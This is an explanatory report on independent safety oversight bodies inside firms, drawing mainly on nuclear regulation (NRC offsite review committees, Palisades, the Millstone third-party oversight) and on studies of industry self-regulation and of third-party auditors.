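# Independent safety oversight boards in nuclear, pharmaceutical and financial firms

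## What an independent oversight body inside a firm is

An independent oversight body is a committee, board or hired reviewer that examines one firm's conduct and does not answer to the managers whose work it examines. Such bodies are most common where a firm's mistakes can hurt people outside it, such as the neighbours of a nuclear plant or the depositors of a bank. Some are made up of company directors or employees from another part of the business, while others are outsiders on contract. In several industries the law requires them. They could also be a model for companies that develop advanced AI, where the public has to rely heavily on what the firm knows about its own products.

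### Knowledge and motive

The people who run a dangerous operation usually understand it best. In *Management-Based Regulation*, an analysis of rules that require firms to plan for their own hazards, Coglianese and Lazer (2003) assume that it generally costs a firm less than a government to work out how the firm's actions lead to harm, and that the firm's interests only partly overlap with the public's. A food company that poisons its customers will go out of business, so it has its own reasons to keep its products clean. It has less reason to look for hazards that would hurt other people but not the firm, or to share what it knows with a regulator.

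Pay can widen the gap. A plant manager whose bonus depends on output loses money by shutting down for repairs, so *Safety Culture* (1991), a report by expert advisers to the International Atomic Energy Agency, asked nuclear operators not to base incentives on production alone. The problem extends well beyond nuclear power. *Profitable Misconduct* (2026), a paper on corporate governance, shows that managers' pay contracts often undermine the enforcement of the law against both companies and managers. It also shows that reducing penalties for firms with compliance programmes can make misconduct more profitable and increase the total harm, which complicates the case for internal oversight.

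Government inspectors earn no production bonus, but they see less of a firm's work than its own inspectors do. *Enforced Self-Regulation*, by the criminologist John Braithwaite (1982), draws on interviews with more than 200 senior executives at fifty transnational companies, many of them in the drug industry. At one Australian subsidiary of an American drug firm, headquarters sent inspectors, usually three, twice a year. They came unannounced and stayed for over a week. The government health department sent one inspector for one day a year, and the staff knew the date beforehand. An American executive told Braithwaite that the company instructed its officers to answer questions from Food and Drug Administration (FDA) inspectors but to volunteer nothing. The company's own compliance staff could question anyone about anything.

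Insiders could also plant understrength samples to test laboratory staff, which government inspectors had no legal authority to do. One quality manager suspected that if his staff measured a product at 80% strength, they would assume the test was faulty and record 100%, so he periodically slipped such samples into the run to see whether they would catch them.

These are executives' accounts of their own companies, from the more reputable end of one industry, and they are more than forty years old. Braithwaite himself wrote that firms were more capable of policing themselves than the government was, but "not necessarily more willing". He thought voluntary programmes would stop violations that cost the company money, and others that cost nothing to stop. Managers would even give up some short-term gains to keep employees in the habit of following rules, but he thought companies commonly failed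 to act on recommendations that asked for more than that.

An oversight body is an attempt to put an insider's access in the hands of people who have no production target to meet.

### Regulators, auditors and directors

An independent oversight body monitors one firm and has only the powers that a statute, a licence, a contract or the firm's own charter gives it. A regulator is an arm of government that writes rules for a whole industry and can fine a firm or withdraw its licence. Neither takes over the managers' duty to run the firm safely. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses and inspects civilian reactors, said in its *Final Safety Culture Policy Statement* (2011) that the organisations doing the regulated work bear the primary responsibility for safety.

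Regulators have good reason to make firms keep oversight bodies. Coglianese and Lazer argue that a government can prescribe equipment when firms are much alike, and can set limits on harm when it can measure it. Where firms differ and harm is hard to measure, both methods work badly, and the government may do better to require each firm to study and manage its own risks. Severe accidents fit this description because an inspector cannot measure the harm from an accident that has not happened. Braithwaite proposed a strong version of this idea, in which each company would write its own rules for government approval and run its own inspection group. Government inspectors would spend most of their time checking that the group was independent and tough.

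Internal auditors resemble an oversight body more closely than regulators do. Under the Three Lines Model of the Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), a professional association, the board hires and fires the chief auditor, and the auditors have free access to people and records and stay out of the decisions they audit. But they cover the whole organisation's governance and controls, whereas an oversight body usually watches one hazard and has members who know it well. For example, an auditor can establish that a plant followed its procedure for inspecting a pipe, while a committee of reactor engineers can ask whether that procedure would find a crack. The distinction is not sharp, and the IIA accepts that some firms put inspection and investigation inside the audit department and others keep them separate.

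The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA) holds that risk and compliance staff are never fully independent of management, whatever their reporting line, because their advice and testing form part of management's decisions. The corporate inspectors whom Braithwaite admired were not independent by that standard either.

An ordinary board of directors sets the firm's direction and appetite for risk, delegates the work to executives, and depends on those same executives for information about how it is going. In some countries the chief executive may also chair the board. Safety also competes with everything else on the board's agenda. Directors can solve part of this by forming a smaller committee devoted to one subject, as large banks do with their board risk committees.

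### Standing or imposed, advice or stop authority

A standing body exists before anything has gone wrong, whereas a regulator imposes an overseer after a failure by making the firm hire an outside reviewer, usually for a fixed period. Braithwaite described some early measures similar to imposed oversight, in which the Federal Trade Commission had ordered companies that misled consumers to adopt new policies, monitor their own compliance with them, and keep records that the commission could check.

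A standing body may catch a problem early, but it must persuade managers who have had no recent scare. An imposed overseer arrives once the damage has happened and leaves in a few years, but everyone at the firm pays attention to it, and a regulator is waiting for its report.

The other distinction is between advice and stop authority, the power to halt or delay an activity. For example, *Appendix B to Part 50*, the NRC's quality assurance regulation for American nuclear plants, provides for "hold points", stages beyond which work may not proceed until a designated representative consents. That representative acts for the company building or running the plant, so stop authority does not have to belong to an outsider.

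The body's independence does not have to be absolute. In some of the American drug companies that Braithwaite studied, the quality control director decided in writing whether each batch of a drug was fit for sale, and only the company's president could overrule the decision, also in writing. Braithwaite expected few presidents to try it, because a ruined batch matters much less to a president than to a marketing manager, and a president would be foolish to risk the blame for injured customers. The argument is convincing for a single batch, but it would be much less convincing for a decision to stop the company's main product, because then the president has as much to lose from the delay as anyone.

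### Six questions to ask of any oversight body

Two committees with the same name can differ greatly in what they are able to do. The answers to six questions bring out the differences:

1. Who appoints the members?
2. Who pays them?
3. What may they see?
4. What may they order?
5. To whom do they report?
6. What happens when someone overrules them?

Harrow Chemicals, an invented firm, stores a toxic gas near a town. Its board appoints three outside engineers for five years each and pays them from a budget that the chief executive cannot cut. The engineers may read any maintenance record and interview any worker. They can delay the restart of a unit for three days, but they cannot close the plant. They report to the board. If the chief executive overrules them, he must give his reasons in writing, and the regulator gets a copy. If the plant manager instead picked the engineers and renewed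 their contracts every year, they would have the same formal powers but a strong reason not to use them.

Pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat provide experimental evidence that this kind of dependence matters. Since 1996, the most polluting plants there had been required to hire private auditors, who measured emissions and reported to the state regulator. As safeguards, auditors needed recertification every two years, could not audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and could lose their certificates for inaccurate reports. Even so, audits often sold for less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

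*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year trial with 473 plants. The researchers randomly chose half of the plants, assigned each an auditor at random and paid the auditor a flat fee from a central pool. A technical agency made unannounced visits to repeat a sample of the auditors' readings. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

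Under the old system, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a plant within the legal limit. For particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant, Duflo and colleagues report that auditors found 7% of plants over the limit when the true figure was 59%. The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by 80%. Some auditors worked under both systems at the same time and were more truthful under the new one, so better auditors alone don't explain the improvement. Plants responded by polluting less on average, and the dirtiest plants made the largest cuts.

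The researchers introduced the changes to appointment and pay together with the repeat visits, so nobody can say how much each contributed to the effect. An emission reading is also easy to check by taking another one, whereas most oversight bodies give opinions, such as whether a reactor is ready to restart, that no instrument could show to be wrong. The experiment is good evidence that a reviewer whom the firm chooses and pays will shade the results, but weaker evidence that a new appointment procedure would be enough to stop it.

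Access and reporting can conflict. The legal scholar Christopher Stone, quoted by Braithwaite, observed that bad news tends not to move up an organisation because employees learn what their superiors do not want to hear. The FDA tried to counter this by requiring laboratories to have quality assurance units that reported problems to management. Industry objected that if FDA officials could read the units' reports, the units would stop being frank and start writing for the public. The FDA gave way and decided that its inspectors would not ask for the findings.

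Braithwaite proposed a compromise in which the inspection group's routine reports would stay inside the company as long as management followed its advice. If management let a violation continue, the head of the group would have to tell the regulator, and would commit a crime by keeping quiet. Nobody had yet tried the proposal as a whole, but it shows why managers' ability to overrule an adviser deserves as much attention as the adviser's formal power. An adviser whom managers cannot ignore without the regulator finding out may have more influence than one with a veto that the chief executive can quietly reverse.

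Reporting lines matter because they determine who controls careers. *Appendix B to Part 50* requires quality staff to report to a level of management that gives them "sufficient independence from cost and schedule" when those conflict with safety. No such rule closes every gap. Braithwaite noted that executives could still squeeze troublesome inspectors' budgets, refuse their travel requests or move them to worse offices. He admitted that complete independence was impossible, and that this was the main worry of people who read his drafts. He replied that he had seen tough compliance groups in drug companies frequently win arguments against executives who wanted to put profit first.

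### Safety culture

An organisation's safety culture is the set of shared attitudes and habits that determine how much weight it gives to safety. The International Nuclear Safety Advisory Group, the panel behind the IAEA report, introduced the term in its 1986 review of the Chernobyl accident. The term became widely used before people agreed on its meaning, and in 1991 the panel defined it as the characteristics and attitudes which ensure that safety issues at nuclear plants receive, as an overriding priority, "the attention warranted by their significance".

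The NRC's 2011 definition of safety culture puts more stress on conflict between goals. It includes a commitment by leaders and individuals "to emphasize safety over competing goals", which the NRC says are usually production, schedule and cost. The NRC lists nine traits of a good safety culture, including a questioning attitude, which its staff added out of concern about complacency, and an environment in which people can raise concerns without fear of retaliation.

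Attitudes are hard to inspect. The IAEA's panel expected every organisation to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already". It therefore looked for visible signs, such as whether nuclear safety is an important item at board meetings and whether managers consider a person's attitude to safety before promoting them. The NRC chose not to monitor values and left that task to the companies. Its policy statement is not enforceable.

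Members of an oversight body are in a better position to judge a firm's culture, because they can come back month after month and find out what happened to the engineer who raised a problem. But they also depend on that culture, because if staff are afraid to speak, the papers that reach the committee will look fine even when there are problems.

### Nuclear plants, drug companies and banks

The nuclear, pharmaceutical and financial industries have long experience with independent oversight bodies. In nuclear power, a company with a government licence to operate a plant (a licensee) has an offsite review committee that reviews safety separately from the plant's staff.

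The drug industry has two different arrangements. During a clinical trial, a monitoring board may review the results as they accumulate and advise the sponsor (the company or institution that runs and pays for the trial) whether to continue. After a fraud settlement, a company may have to sign a corporate integrity agreement, usually for five years, and hire an outside firm to test its compliance.

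The failure of a large bank can harm customers and other banks as well as its shareholders. After the 2008 financial crisis, American law began to require large banks to have board risk committees.

Most of the cases that outsiders can study in detail are American, largely because of what American agencies publish. The NRC keeps an online library of public documents that it has written or received, including correspondence with licensees, and the federal health department posts its corporate integrity agreements. Even this record is skewed toward failures, because investigators write long reports about committees that missed something and seldom write about a committee that persuaded a plant manager to drop a bad plan.

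## Offsite safety review committees at nuclear utilities

An American nuclear plant normally has two safety committees. The onsite committee consists of plant staff and deals with safety questions as they come up. The offsite review committee, which many companies call a nuclear safety review board, draws most of its members from outside the plant. It typically meets a few times a year and takes a longer view. A separate quality assurance department audits and inspects the work.

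### Where the requirement comes from

A company that wants to run a reactor must show the NRC that it is technically qualified. The NRC's *Standard Review Plan* (1981) explains how the agency's staff should judge an applicant's arrangements for reviewing its operations. Applicants may depart from the plan if they offer an alternative that the staff will accept.

The manual calls for three layers of review. Plant staff from several disciplines review proposed changes, tests and unplanned events. People independent of the plant's operating organisation examine activities that affect safety. The manual refers to an industry standard, ANSI N18.7, for the details of their work. The last layer is a group of at least five full-time engineers who work at the site but report to a corporate official outside the chain of command for power production.

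The NRC asked for this engineering group after a reactor partly melted down at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979. The engineers watch operations and maintenance, and report to management at least monthly. They need only an engineering degree and two to four years' experience, so a company could meet the requirement with fairly junior people.

### One company's rules

Each company sets out the detailed rules for its committee in its own documents. Constellation Energy Nuclear Group, which ran a fleet of American reactors including Calvert Cliffs in Maryland, put its rules in a quality assurance topical report, a document that describes a company's quality programme for the NRC's approval. The report, introduced by a *Corporate Statement of Quality Assurance Policy*, covers the rules for the offsite board in a single page.

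| | Onsite committee | Offsite board |
|---|---|---|
| Name | Plant Operations Review Committee | Nuclear Safety Review Board |
| Size | At least five | At least five |
| Appointment | The plant general manager appoints everyone | The chief nuclear officer appoints the chair, who appoints the rest |
| Plant staff | No limit | A minority at most |
| Meetings | At least monthly | At least every six months |
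| Quorum | Chair or vice chair, plus two members | A majority, including the chair or vice chair; only a minority may have line responsibility for running a company reactor |
| Advises | Plant general manager | Chief nuclear officer |

On a board of five, no more than two members could come from the plant. A quorum was three, of whom only one could be a manager who ran a reactor for the company. The others could be company employees or people from other organisations, so the board was independent of the plant but not of the company. The chief nuclear officer, who was responsible for keeping all the company's reactors running, appointed the board's chair, oversaw its activities and received its advice.

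Together, the reviewers had to be competent in twelve fields, including metallurgy, radiochemistry, training and emergency planning. One person could cover several fields, and the chair could bring in consultants.

Constellation's reviewers had to check that the plants followed their licences, review significant changes and tests, and make sure staff promptly investigated any event serious enough to report to the NRC. They were also meant to spot "trends that may not be apparent to a day-to-day observer". The board reviewed each site's quality assurance programme at least once every two years. A new plant needed a working board a year before it first loaded fuel.

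Neither committee could stop work, but the quality assurance staff could, under a federal rule that requires them to have enough independence from cost and schedule. Constellation's head of quality could suspend unsatisfactory work, and the quality manager at each site could stop work there. The site quality managers reported to the quality department at headquarters, with a functional reporting line to their site's vice president.

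If another department disputed a quality finding, site managers tried to settle the dispute. If they couldn't, it went to the fleet's head of quality and the site vice president, then to the chief nuclear officer, and finally to the chief executive. Neither the offsite board nor anyone outside the company had a role in this process.

### A plant change and a reported event

Suppose engineers at a Constellation plant want to replace a valve in the emergency cooling system with a different model. Because the valve affects nuclear safety, the onsite committee reviews the design and decides in writing whether the change needs a licence amendment. If it does, the committee reviews the proposed amendment before the company sends it to the NRC. The committee then recommends approval or disapproval to the plant general manager, who makes the decision.

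If the onsite committee and the general manager disagree, the committee must notify the site vice president and the chair of the offsite board in writing within 24 hours. The notice does not halt the work, and the general manager still resolves the disagreement. The board's chair can ask the onsite committee for a special review, and the board can advise the chief nuclear officer to step in. But the board's next scheduled meeting may be almost six months away, and by then the valve could be in service.

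The 24-hour notice gave the general manager a reason to reconsider, since two senior people would learn of the disagreement straight away. It was weaker than Braithwaite's proposed duty to tell the regulator, because it went only to people inside Constellation or on its board. The rules required no notice if the chief nuclear officer rejected the offsite board's own advice.

The onsite committee investigates events, such as the discovery that a backup pump has been out of service for longer than the plant's technical specifications allow. These specifications are the operating limits and conditions attached to the licence. The committee then sends a report, with recommendations for preventing a repeat, to the general manager, the site vice president, the chief nuclear officer and the chair of the offsite board.

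The board then reviews the investigation and its recommendations. If an idle pump is the third similar mistake in two years, the board should ask why the earlier remedies failed, even if the incident looks like carelessness on its own. The board relies heavily on the plant's account of what happened, though its members also see audit results and can carry out their own audits.

### What internal auditors found at ten plants

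In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (1998), David Lochbaum, a nuclear safety engineer at the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, examined who discovered problems at ten nuclear plants from November 1996 to January 1998. He chose the plants to represent all nine combinations of reactor type and containment design then in use. One was Millstone Unit 3 in Connecticut, whose owner was then under NRC orders to hire outside overseers. For each plant, he reviewed about 50 reports from the owner and 25 from the NRC, and he also talked to workers, inspectors and people living nearby.

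The reports described more than 200 problems, and the plants' internal auditors had not found any of them. NRC inspectors had found 16%, and plant workers had found 15% during tests. Some problems became obvious only when equipment broke. Staff or inspectors caught 58% of the problems at the first opportunity and missed the rest at least once.

The government's inspectors found more than thirty problems at these plants and the company's auditors found none. This is a poor result for the auditors, and it runs against the advantage that Braithwaite saw in company inspectors. Lochbaum attributed 44% of the problems to poor procedures, which may partly explain the result, because an auditor who checks only whether staff followed a procedure will not discover that the procedure is wrong. He concluded that the auditors were finding minor faults instead of serious ones, and recommended better training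 or incentives for them.

The count may be unfair to the auditors because Lochbaum could include only what appeared in the reports, and he acknowledged that companies had to report difficulties but not successes. If an auditor noticed a weakness and the plant fixed it before it caused a reportable problem, it might never have entered the count. Even so, an audit programme that worked well should have found at least a few of the 200.

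Lochbaum's totals do not count offsite committees separately, so the study provides much less evidence about them. A board that meets twice a year is unlikely to be the first to find a stuck valve. Its main job is to notice patterns, and at some of these plants problems went undiscovered until several incidents had pointed to them. The boards may have missed the patterns, or raised them and failed to persuade management. The review board at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant where internal oversight missed serious corrosion of the reactor, provides more direct evidence.

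The auditors' failure still matters for the boards, because boards read audits. Constellation expected its board to monitor audit results so that it would review anything that could affect safety. If the auditors report only trivial faults, the board will get a falsely reassuring picture of the plant.

### How the requirement loosened

Many of the rules for internal review were originally part of the licence. The American Nuclear Society's *Managerial, Administrative, and Quality Assurance Controls for the Operational Phase* (2012), a later edition of N18.7, dates the society's first work on the standard to 1969, before there were formal quality assurance requirements for running a plant. At that time, the licence's technical specifications contained many of the management controls later called quality assurance.

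A company cannot change its technical specifications without the NRC's approval. For example, in *Application for amends to Licenses DPR-32 & DPR-37*, an old filing that the agency released online in 2018, the owner of two reactors applied to amend both licences so that a new management committee could take over offsite review from an existing group.

The people who drafted the first version of N18.7 had mostly worked in reactor operations, so the industry had a large part in writing its own standard. The NRC endorsed the 1976 edition. After Three Mile Island, the American Nuclear Society revised the text to include the lessons of the accident, and it published further editions in 1988, 1994 and 2006. The NRC did not update its guidance to endorse any of these, and utilities kept using a standard that predated the accident. According to the society, many utilities also adopted alternatives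 through the procedures for changing licences and quality programmes.

A committee's rules are easier to change when they are in the quality assurance programme instead of the technical specifications. A utility could revise its programme without the agency's prior approval if the change did not reduce the commitments the agency had accepted (NRC, 1999). In June 1995 the Nuclear Energy Institute, the industry's trade association, petitioned the NRC to let utilities make a broader range of changes without prior approval.

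Opponents pointed out that plant components were ageing and that the NRC had no effective performance indicators to show whether the changes were doing harm. They also saw the petition as part of a wider industry tendency to cut safety jobs to save money. The NRC staff agreed in principle that utilities should have more freedom, but rejected the institute's proposed test for deciding which changes needed approval.

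In 1999 the NRC proposed its own version in *Changes to Quality Assurance Programs*, which would let utilities make routine or administrative changes without advance review, to reduce costs and paperwork. A utility could also adopt an alternative that NRC staff had already approved for another plant, if the reasons for the approval applied to its own. A less demanding arrangement at one plant could therefore spread to others without a new NRC decision each time.

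### The 2016 bulletin and the industry's peer reviewers

The industry went further in 2016. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *Streamlined Use of Off-Site Review Committee* (EB 16-23), one of a series of "efficiency bulletins" for utilities, set out a three-phase plan. A utility would first remove the formal licensing requirement for the committee. In the next two phases, it would scale the committee back to what it needed to satisfy the Corporate Independent Oversight objective in the performance standards of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

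The nuclear industry founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) as a peer group after Three Mile Island. INPO assesses plant safety and sets standards, but it is not a regulator. Lochbaum could not use its assessments in 1998 because they were not public.

The institute's stated reason for the change was that oversight should assess a plant's performance accurately and efficiently. Without fixed licensing terms, a utility could plan and target the committee's work better. A companion bulletin, the Nuclear Energy Institute's *Optimized Corporate Oversight and Assessment*, proposed removing redundancy among the groups that check on a plant while keeping the best degree of outside perspective at each level of the organisation.

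This argument has some merit. A rule that five people must meet every six months does not guarantee that anyone will ask a difficult question. A committee working through a fixed agenda may have little time left for the plant's worst problem. If several groups read the same reports and interview the same managers, fewer reviewers with more time might well learn more.

Reactor designers install backup systems because any single system can fail, and reviewers fail too. The auditors missed every problem on Lochbaum's list, so their plants relied on the other layers. Removing a layer because it duplicates another is safe only if the remaining layer works.

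The change also makes the committee harder to check from outside. Anyone can read a commitment in a public licence document, and the NRC can hold the company to it. A utility bound only by an INPO objective answers to an organisation that the industry created, and if INPO keeps its assessments private, the public cannot tell whether a smaller committee meets the standard. The minimum requirements matter most when a company is short of money, because its executives then have the strongest reason to cut back on reviewers.

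The bulletin could not change any licence by itself. Each utility had to change its own documents, and plants had been using different approaches for decades, so an outsider cannot tell from the name "offsite review committee" which rules apply.

INPO also worked with the NRC to prepare the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026, in which the United States explains its safety system to other countries for peer review. INPO developed a section on what the industry has done to ensure safety.

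### Palisades in 2026

The Palisades plant in Michigan had to rebuild its oversight almost from the beginning. Its former owner, Entergy, closed the reactor in May 2022, and Holtec International took over the site to dismantle it. Holtec then decided to restart the plant, which would make it the first American reactor to return to service after closing for decommissioning. The NRC approved Holtec's request to reinstate the technical specifications and the quality assurance programme, among other things.

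The Palisades plant has a nuclear safety review board, which Holtec International describes as an independent body that reports to senior executives. Its duties include reviewing safety culture, significant events, proposed design changes and the plant's system for correcting problems. The NRC has a separate Palisades Restart Panel, which oversees the agency's licensing and inspection work at the plant under the *Palisades Restart Panel Charter*.

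Holtec names three members. The chair, Michael Rencheck, is a former chief executive of the electricity company Bruce Power. Edward Callan was vice president of Three Mile Island and has also run nuclear oversight for the utility Exelon. Joel Gebbie is a former chief nuclear officer of American Electric Power who now works as a consultant.

Members of the Palisades review committee know the business well, and none of them appears to have a job running the plant. They also belong to the same small professional community as the executives they advise. Callan previously chaired a subcommittee of another utility's review board, and Gebbie's consulting work includes offsite safety review boards. This experience helps them see when a plant is falling behind its peers. It could also make a member reluctant to get a reputation among utility executives for being difficult, although there is no evidence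 that this has happened at Palisades.

The NRC found a problem in the plant's internal oversight while Holtec was preparing for the restart. Its inspectors visited between July and September 2026 after signs that workers might be afraid to speak up. The NRC's *Safety-Conscious Work Environment Issue of Concern Follow-up Inspection Report* (2026), sent to Holtec on 13 October, concluded that most staff felt free to raise safety concerns. But it found a "chilled work environment" in the supply chain and quality assurance departments, where employees hesitated to use every available channel because they feared retaliation.

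Fear of speaking up is especially harmful in quality assurance, because the department's protection from cost and schedule pressure is of little use if its staff are afraid to object to bad work. The plant's leaders had opportunities to spot the problem from information in their own corrective action and employee concerns programmes. The steps they took before the inspection had not worked.

The NRC found no violations and remained confident that the problem would not harm the restart, partly because other people independently verify the work. It asked Holtec to have an independent organisation experienced in such assessments evaluate the workplace, and to send a plan within 30 days explaining how the evaluators would be independent of the affected departments.

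The review board's duties include safety culture, so the two departments were within its remit. Rencheck left Bruce Power only in June 2026, and the board in its present form may have been very new when the inspectors arrived in July.

The restart also ran into a mechanical problem. World Nuclear News' *Palisades enters cold shutdown on road to restart* (2026) reports that Holtec paused fuel loading in September after a fuel assembly tilted out of position, and resumed after retrieving it with a purpose-built machine. By 30 November all 204 assemblies were in the reactor and the plant was in cold shutdown, but Holtec still had to do more testing before starting it up.

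## Millstone: outside overseers ordered by the regulator, 1996–1999

In 1996 the NRC ordered the owner of Millstone, a station with three reactors in Waterford, Connecticut, to hire outside overseers for both its engineering repairs and its treatment of employees. The reactors could not restart until the owner had complied. The NRC made a milder version of this demand in 2026, when it asked Holtec to bring in outsiders to evaluate a workplace where people were afraid to speak up.

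### How three reactors came to be shut down

Northeast Nuclear Energy Company (Northeast), part of Northeast Utilities, shut down Unit 1 in November 1995 to refuel it. NRC investigators had found that autumn that Northeast's refuelling practices and its use of the spent fuel cooling system did not match the plant's safety analysis report, in which a licensee describes how its plant is built and run, and why that is safe. If the report is wrong, engineers may rely on incorrect information about the plant when they approve changes.

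Other faults soon stopped the remaining two units, according to the NRC's *Selected Issues Related to Recovery of Millstone Nuclear Power Station Unit 3* (1998). In February 1996 Northeast shut down Unit 2 because debris could have plugged valves in an emergency cooling system. Unit 3 followed in March, after the company found that some valves meant to seal the containment building did not meet NRC requirements. Northeast's analysis of the errors at Unit 1 also suggested that the records for the other two units might be unreliable. In June the NRC moved all three units to a watch list category that required the approval of the agency's five commissioners for a restart.

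Many Millstone workers had complained about safety, and some said that managers had retaliated against them. The NRC was receiving an average of 42 allegations a year from the site. Most had little safety significance, but a few were serious. Since 1991, the company's own studies had found that managers left known problems unresolved and tended to punish the people who raised them. In 1995, outside evaluators hired by the company reported that the old attitudes persisted. When the NRC (1996) reviewed the previous ten years, its reviewers wrote that "none of the findings of this team are new".

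The reviewers also found an attitude at the NRC that allegations were a burden and a distraction from more important work. The agency had under-reacted to claims of discrimination and had poor methods for judging whether workers at a plant felt free to speak.

Millstone's existing oversight bodies had not made up for these problems. NRC staff later described its offsite committee, the Nuclear Review Board, as ineffective at identifying management problems and lacking management support when it did raise them. The company had also systematically removed hold points from its procedures, so quality inspectors had fewer chances to stop bad work.

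### The August order: checking the repairs

On 14 August 1996 the NRC ordered Northeast to contract with a third party for an Independent Corrective Action Verification Program. The company first had to find and correct mismatches between the equipment, the design records and the licence at each unit. The contractor then tested this work by examining selected systems to see whether the company had found the problems and had procedures to keep the records accurate.

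Northeast paid the engineering firm Sargent & Lundy to verify Unit 3 and Parsons to verify Unit 2. Each time Parsons found a mismatch, it filed a discrepancy report that the company had to answer. NRC inspectors also reviewed the repair programme, so the agency did not have to rely on the contractor alone. A unit could not restart until the verification was done.

Northeast gave the results for Unit 2 at a hearing in January 1999, transcribed in the NRC's *Meeting on Status of Third Party Oversight* (1999). Parsons had confirmed no discrepancies at the two most serious levels and 75 at the third, compared with 22 at the third level for Unit 3. Parsons and the NRC also found a weakness in how Northeast carried changes to designs and procedures into its safety analyses. The NRC cited it as an apparent violation, and Northeast widened its own search in response.

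A Northeast vice-president, Marty Bowling, said Unit 2 had more discrepancies partly because it was older and its design was less well documented. Northeast had also let Parsons start too early, before the company's own search was complete. The two totals therefore don't reliably show which unit was in better condition. But the contractors clearly found things that the company had missed, and others could check their findings, for example by comparing the valve shown in a drawing with the one installed in the pipe.

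### The October order: protecting people who raise concerns

The NRC's *Order Requiring Independent Third-Party Oversight* (1996), issued on 24 October, gave Northeast 60 days to write a plan for resolving employees' safety concerns and preventing retaliation. The aim was a "safety-conscious work environment", in which employees feel free to take concerns to their managers or the NRC, and managers review them promptly and report back.

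The company also had 30 days to propose an outside organisation to oversee the plan. The NRC had to approve the organisation and its programme of work, and it held public meetings on the plans. Nobody who had been directly involved in the Millstone activities under review could serve on the team.

In practice the NRC went further in testing independence. Its staff read the team members' résumés, interviewed each member at length by telephone, and asked both the company and the overseer to certify under oath that they were financially independent of each other. The contract barred the overseer from working at any Northeast Utilities site for 12 months after the order ended. The NRC's *Closure of Order Requiring Independent, Third-Party Oversight* (1999) explains that this was to stop the overseer from writing overly positive reports in the hope of future work.

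Northeast chose and paid the overseer, though the NRC could veto its choice. In Gujarat, by contrast, Duflo and colleagues stopped plants from choosing or paying their own auditors.

The order gave the overseer's staff "unfettered site access" once they had met the usual security requirements. They had to report to the company and the NRC at the same time, at least quarterly, so managers could not soften a draft before the regulator saw it. Northeast had to respond to every recommendation but did not have to accept them all.

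When a worker raised a safety concern, the overseer would first encourage the worker to take it to the company, and then to the NRC. If the worker refused to do either, the overseer had to report the concern to the NRC. The overseer could limit who else learned the worker's name but could not withhold it from the NRC.

The overseer had no authority of its own to order a stop, but it had little need for it, because the reactors were already shut down and the commissioners would hear its opinion before deciding whether to let them run. The order set no end date for the oversight, which would continue until Northeast had shown "by its performance" that it had corrected the conditions behind the order. The NRC expected to reconsider the need for oversight after 12 to 24 months.

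### What Little Harbor did

Northeast proposed Little Harbor Consultants in December 1996. The NRC approved the firm conditionally in April 1997 and formally in August, after receiving the financial certifications. Little Harbor began work in the spring without waiting for approval of its oversight plan, accepting that it might have to redo some of the work.

Its president, John Beck, had worked in the nuclear industry for about 30 years. Another leading member, Billie Garde, had followed the NRC's handling of harassment complaints for 15 years and had often criticised it in public, which gave workers who distrusted both the agency and the company some reason to talk to her. Beck later told the commissioners that Northeast had never denied his team information, entry to a meeting or permission to speak to anyone.

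Much of Little Harbor's work dealt with the employee concerns programme, an office that investigates complaints that workers cannot resolve through their supervisors. The office had three or four full-time staff before the order and about 25 by April 1998. In May 1997 Little Harbor reported that Northeast's plan did not cover everything in the order and had no clear criteria for success. In July it found that the programme's staff were not following their own manual, did not resolve concerns consistently, and had lost the confidence of some employees.

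That summer managers disciplined people connected with the training department and removed two contractors who worked on motor-operated valves. Little Harbor investigated both cases. Northeast's nuclear chief executive, Bruce Kenyon, told the commissioners in the NRC's *Briefing on Selected Issues Related to Proposed Restart of Millstone Unit 3* (1998) that the company had reinstated the valve contractors after concluding that their discharge was retaliatory.

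The company then set up an Executive Review Board to examine serious disciplinary action, including written reprimands and dismissals, before managers took it. The board considered whether a proposed punishment was retaliation, or might look enough like it to discourage other workers from speaking up. Several board members were executives, so it was not independent of management, but supervisors could no longer impose serious discipline on their own.

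Little Harbor presented its findings at nine public meetings near the plant between May 1997 and April 1998. By then it had made about 111 recommendations. It had fully accepted Northeast's response to 43 and accepted another 24 while continuing to monitor the results. It was still evaluating 40, and the last four were too recent for Northeast to have replied.

The NRC also checked Little Harbor's work as overseer and found some weaknesses. Little Harbor's first quarterly report did little more than refer to slides from its public presentations, though the next was much fuller. It also did not formally track what the company did about its recommendations until early 1998. Overall, the NRC staff found Little Harbor's work thorough and its criticisms accurate.

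### How the measures moved

Little Harbor relied mainly on structured interviews with a cross-section of workers from every department. It interviewed 239 people in June and July 1997 and 298 in February 1998, asking whether they would raise concerns and whether they trusted managers to handle them. It combined the answers with its investigations and programme reviews to grade Millstone on 12 attributes of a strong safety culture.

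It then grouped the attributes under four success criteria that Northeast had written:

1. Employees are willing to raise concerns.
2. Managers evaluate, prioritise and resolve them effectively.
3. The employee concerns programme deals effectively with those that remain unresolved.
4. Line managers find and fix the parts of the site where the work environment is poor.

The grades ran from red, a significant weakness, through three shades of yellow to green, which meant world class. A grade of red or the lowest yellow was too low for restart. On 7 April 1998 Little Harbor judged all four criteria acceptable. The colours were easy for the public to follow, but they summarised the consultants' judgement, and another team might have set different thresholds.

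Several simpler counts and surveys moved in the same direction.

| Measure | Earlier | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Concerns taken to the company | 96 in 1996 | 199 in 1997 |
| Allegations taken to the NRC | 74 in 1997 | Fewer than one a month in the second half of 1998 |
| Employees' average rating of their managers, from 1 to 8 | 4.71 in November 1996 | 5.80 in November 1997 |
| Problem areas on the company's list | 33 in mid-1997 | 9 in March 1998 |

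The number of problem areas is the least useful of these measures because Northeast had stopped listing troubled groups whose problems it caught early. The NRC warned that this change might have made the count meaningless. Most of the improvement in managers' ratings came before June 1997, when Little Harbor had barely started.

The first two rows are more persuasive together, because a fall in complaints alone could mean that workers had become more frightened, and a rise alone could mean that the plant was getting worse. At Millstone, workers first took many more concerns to the company and later took far fewer to the regulator, as one would expect if they had begun to trust the company's own channel. Millstone had drawn more allegations in 1997 than any other nuclear site in the country, so the later fall was large.

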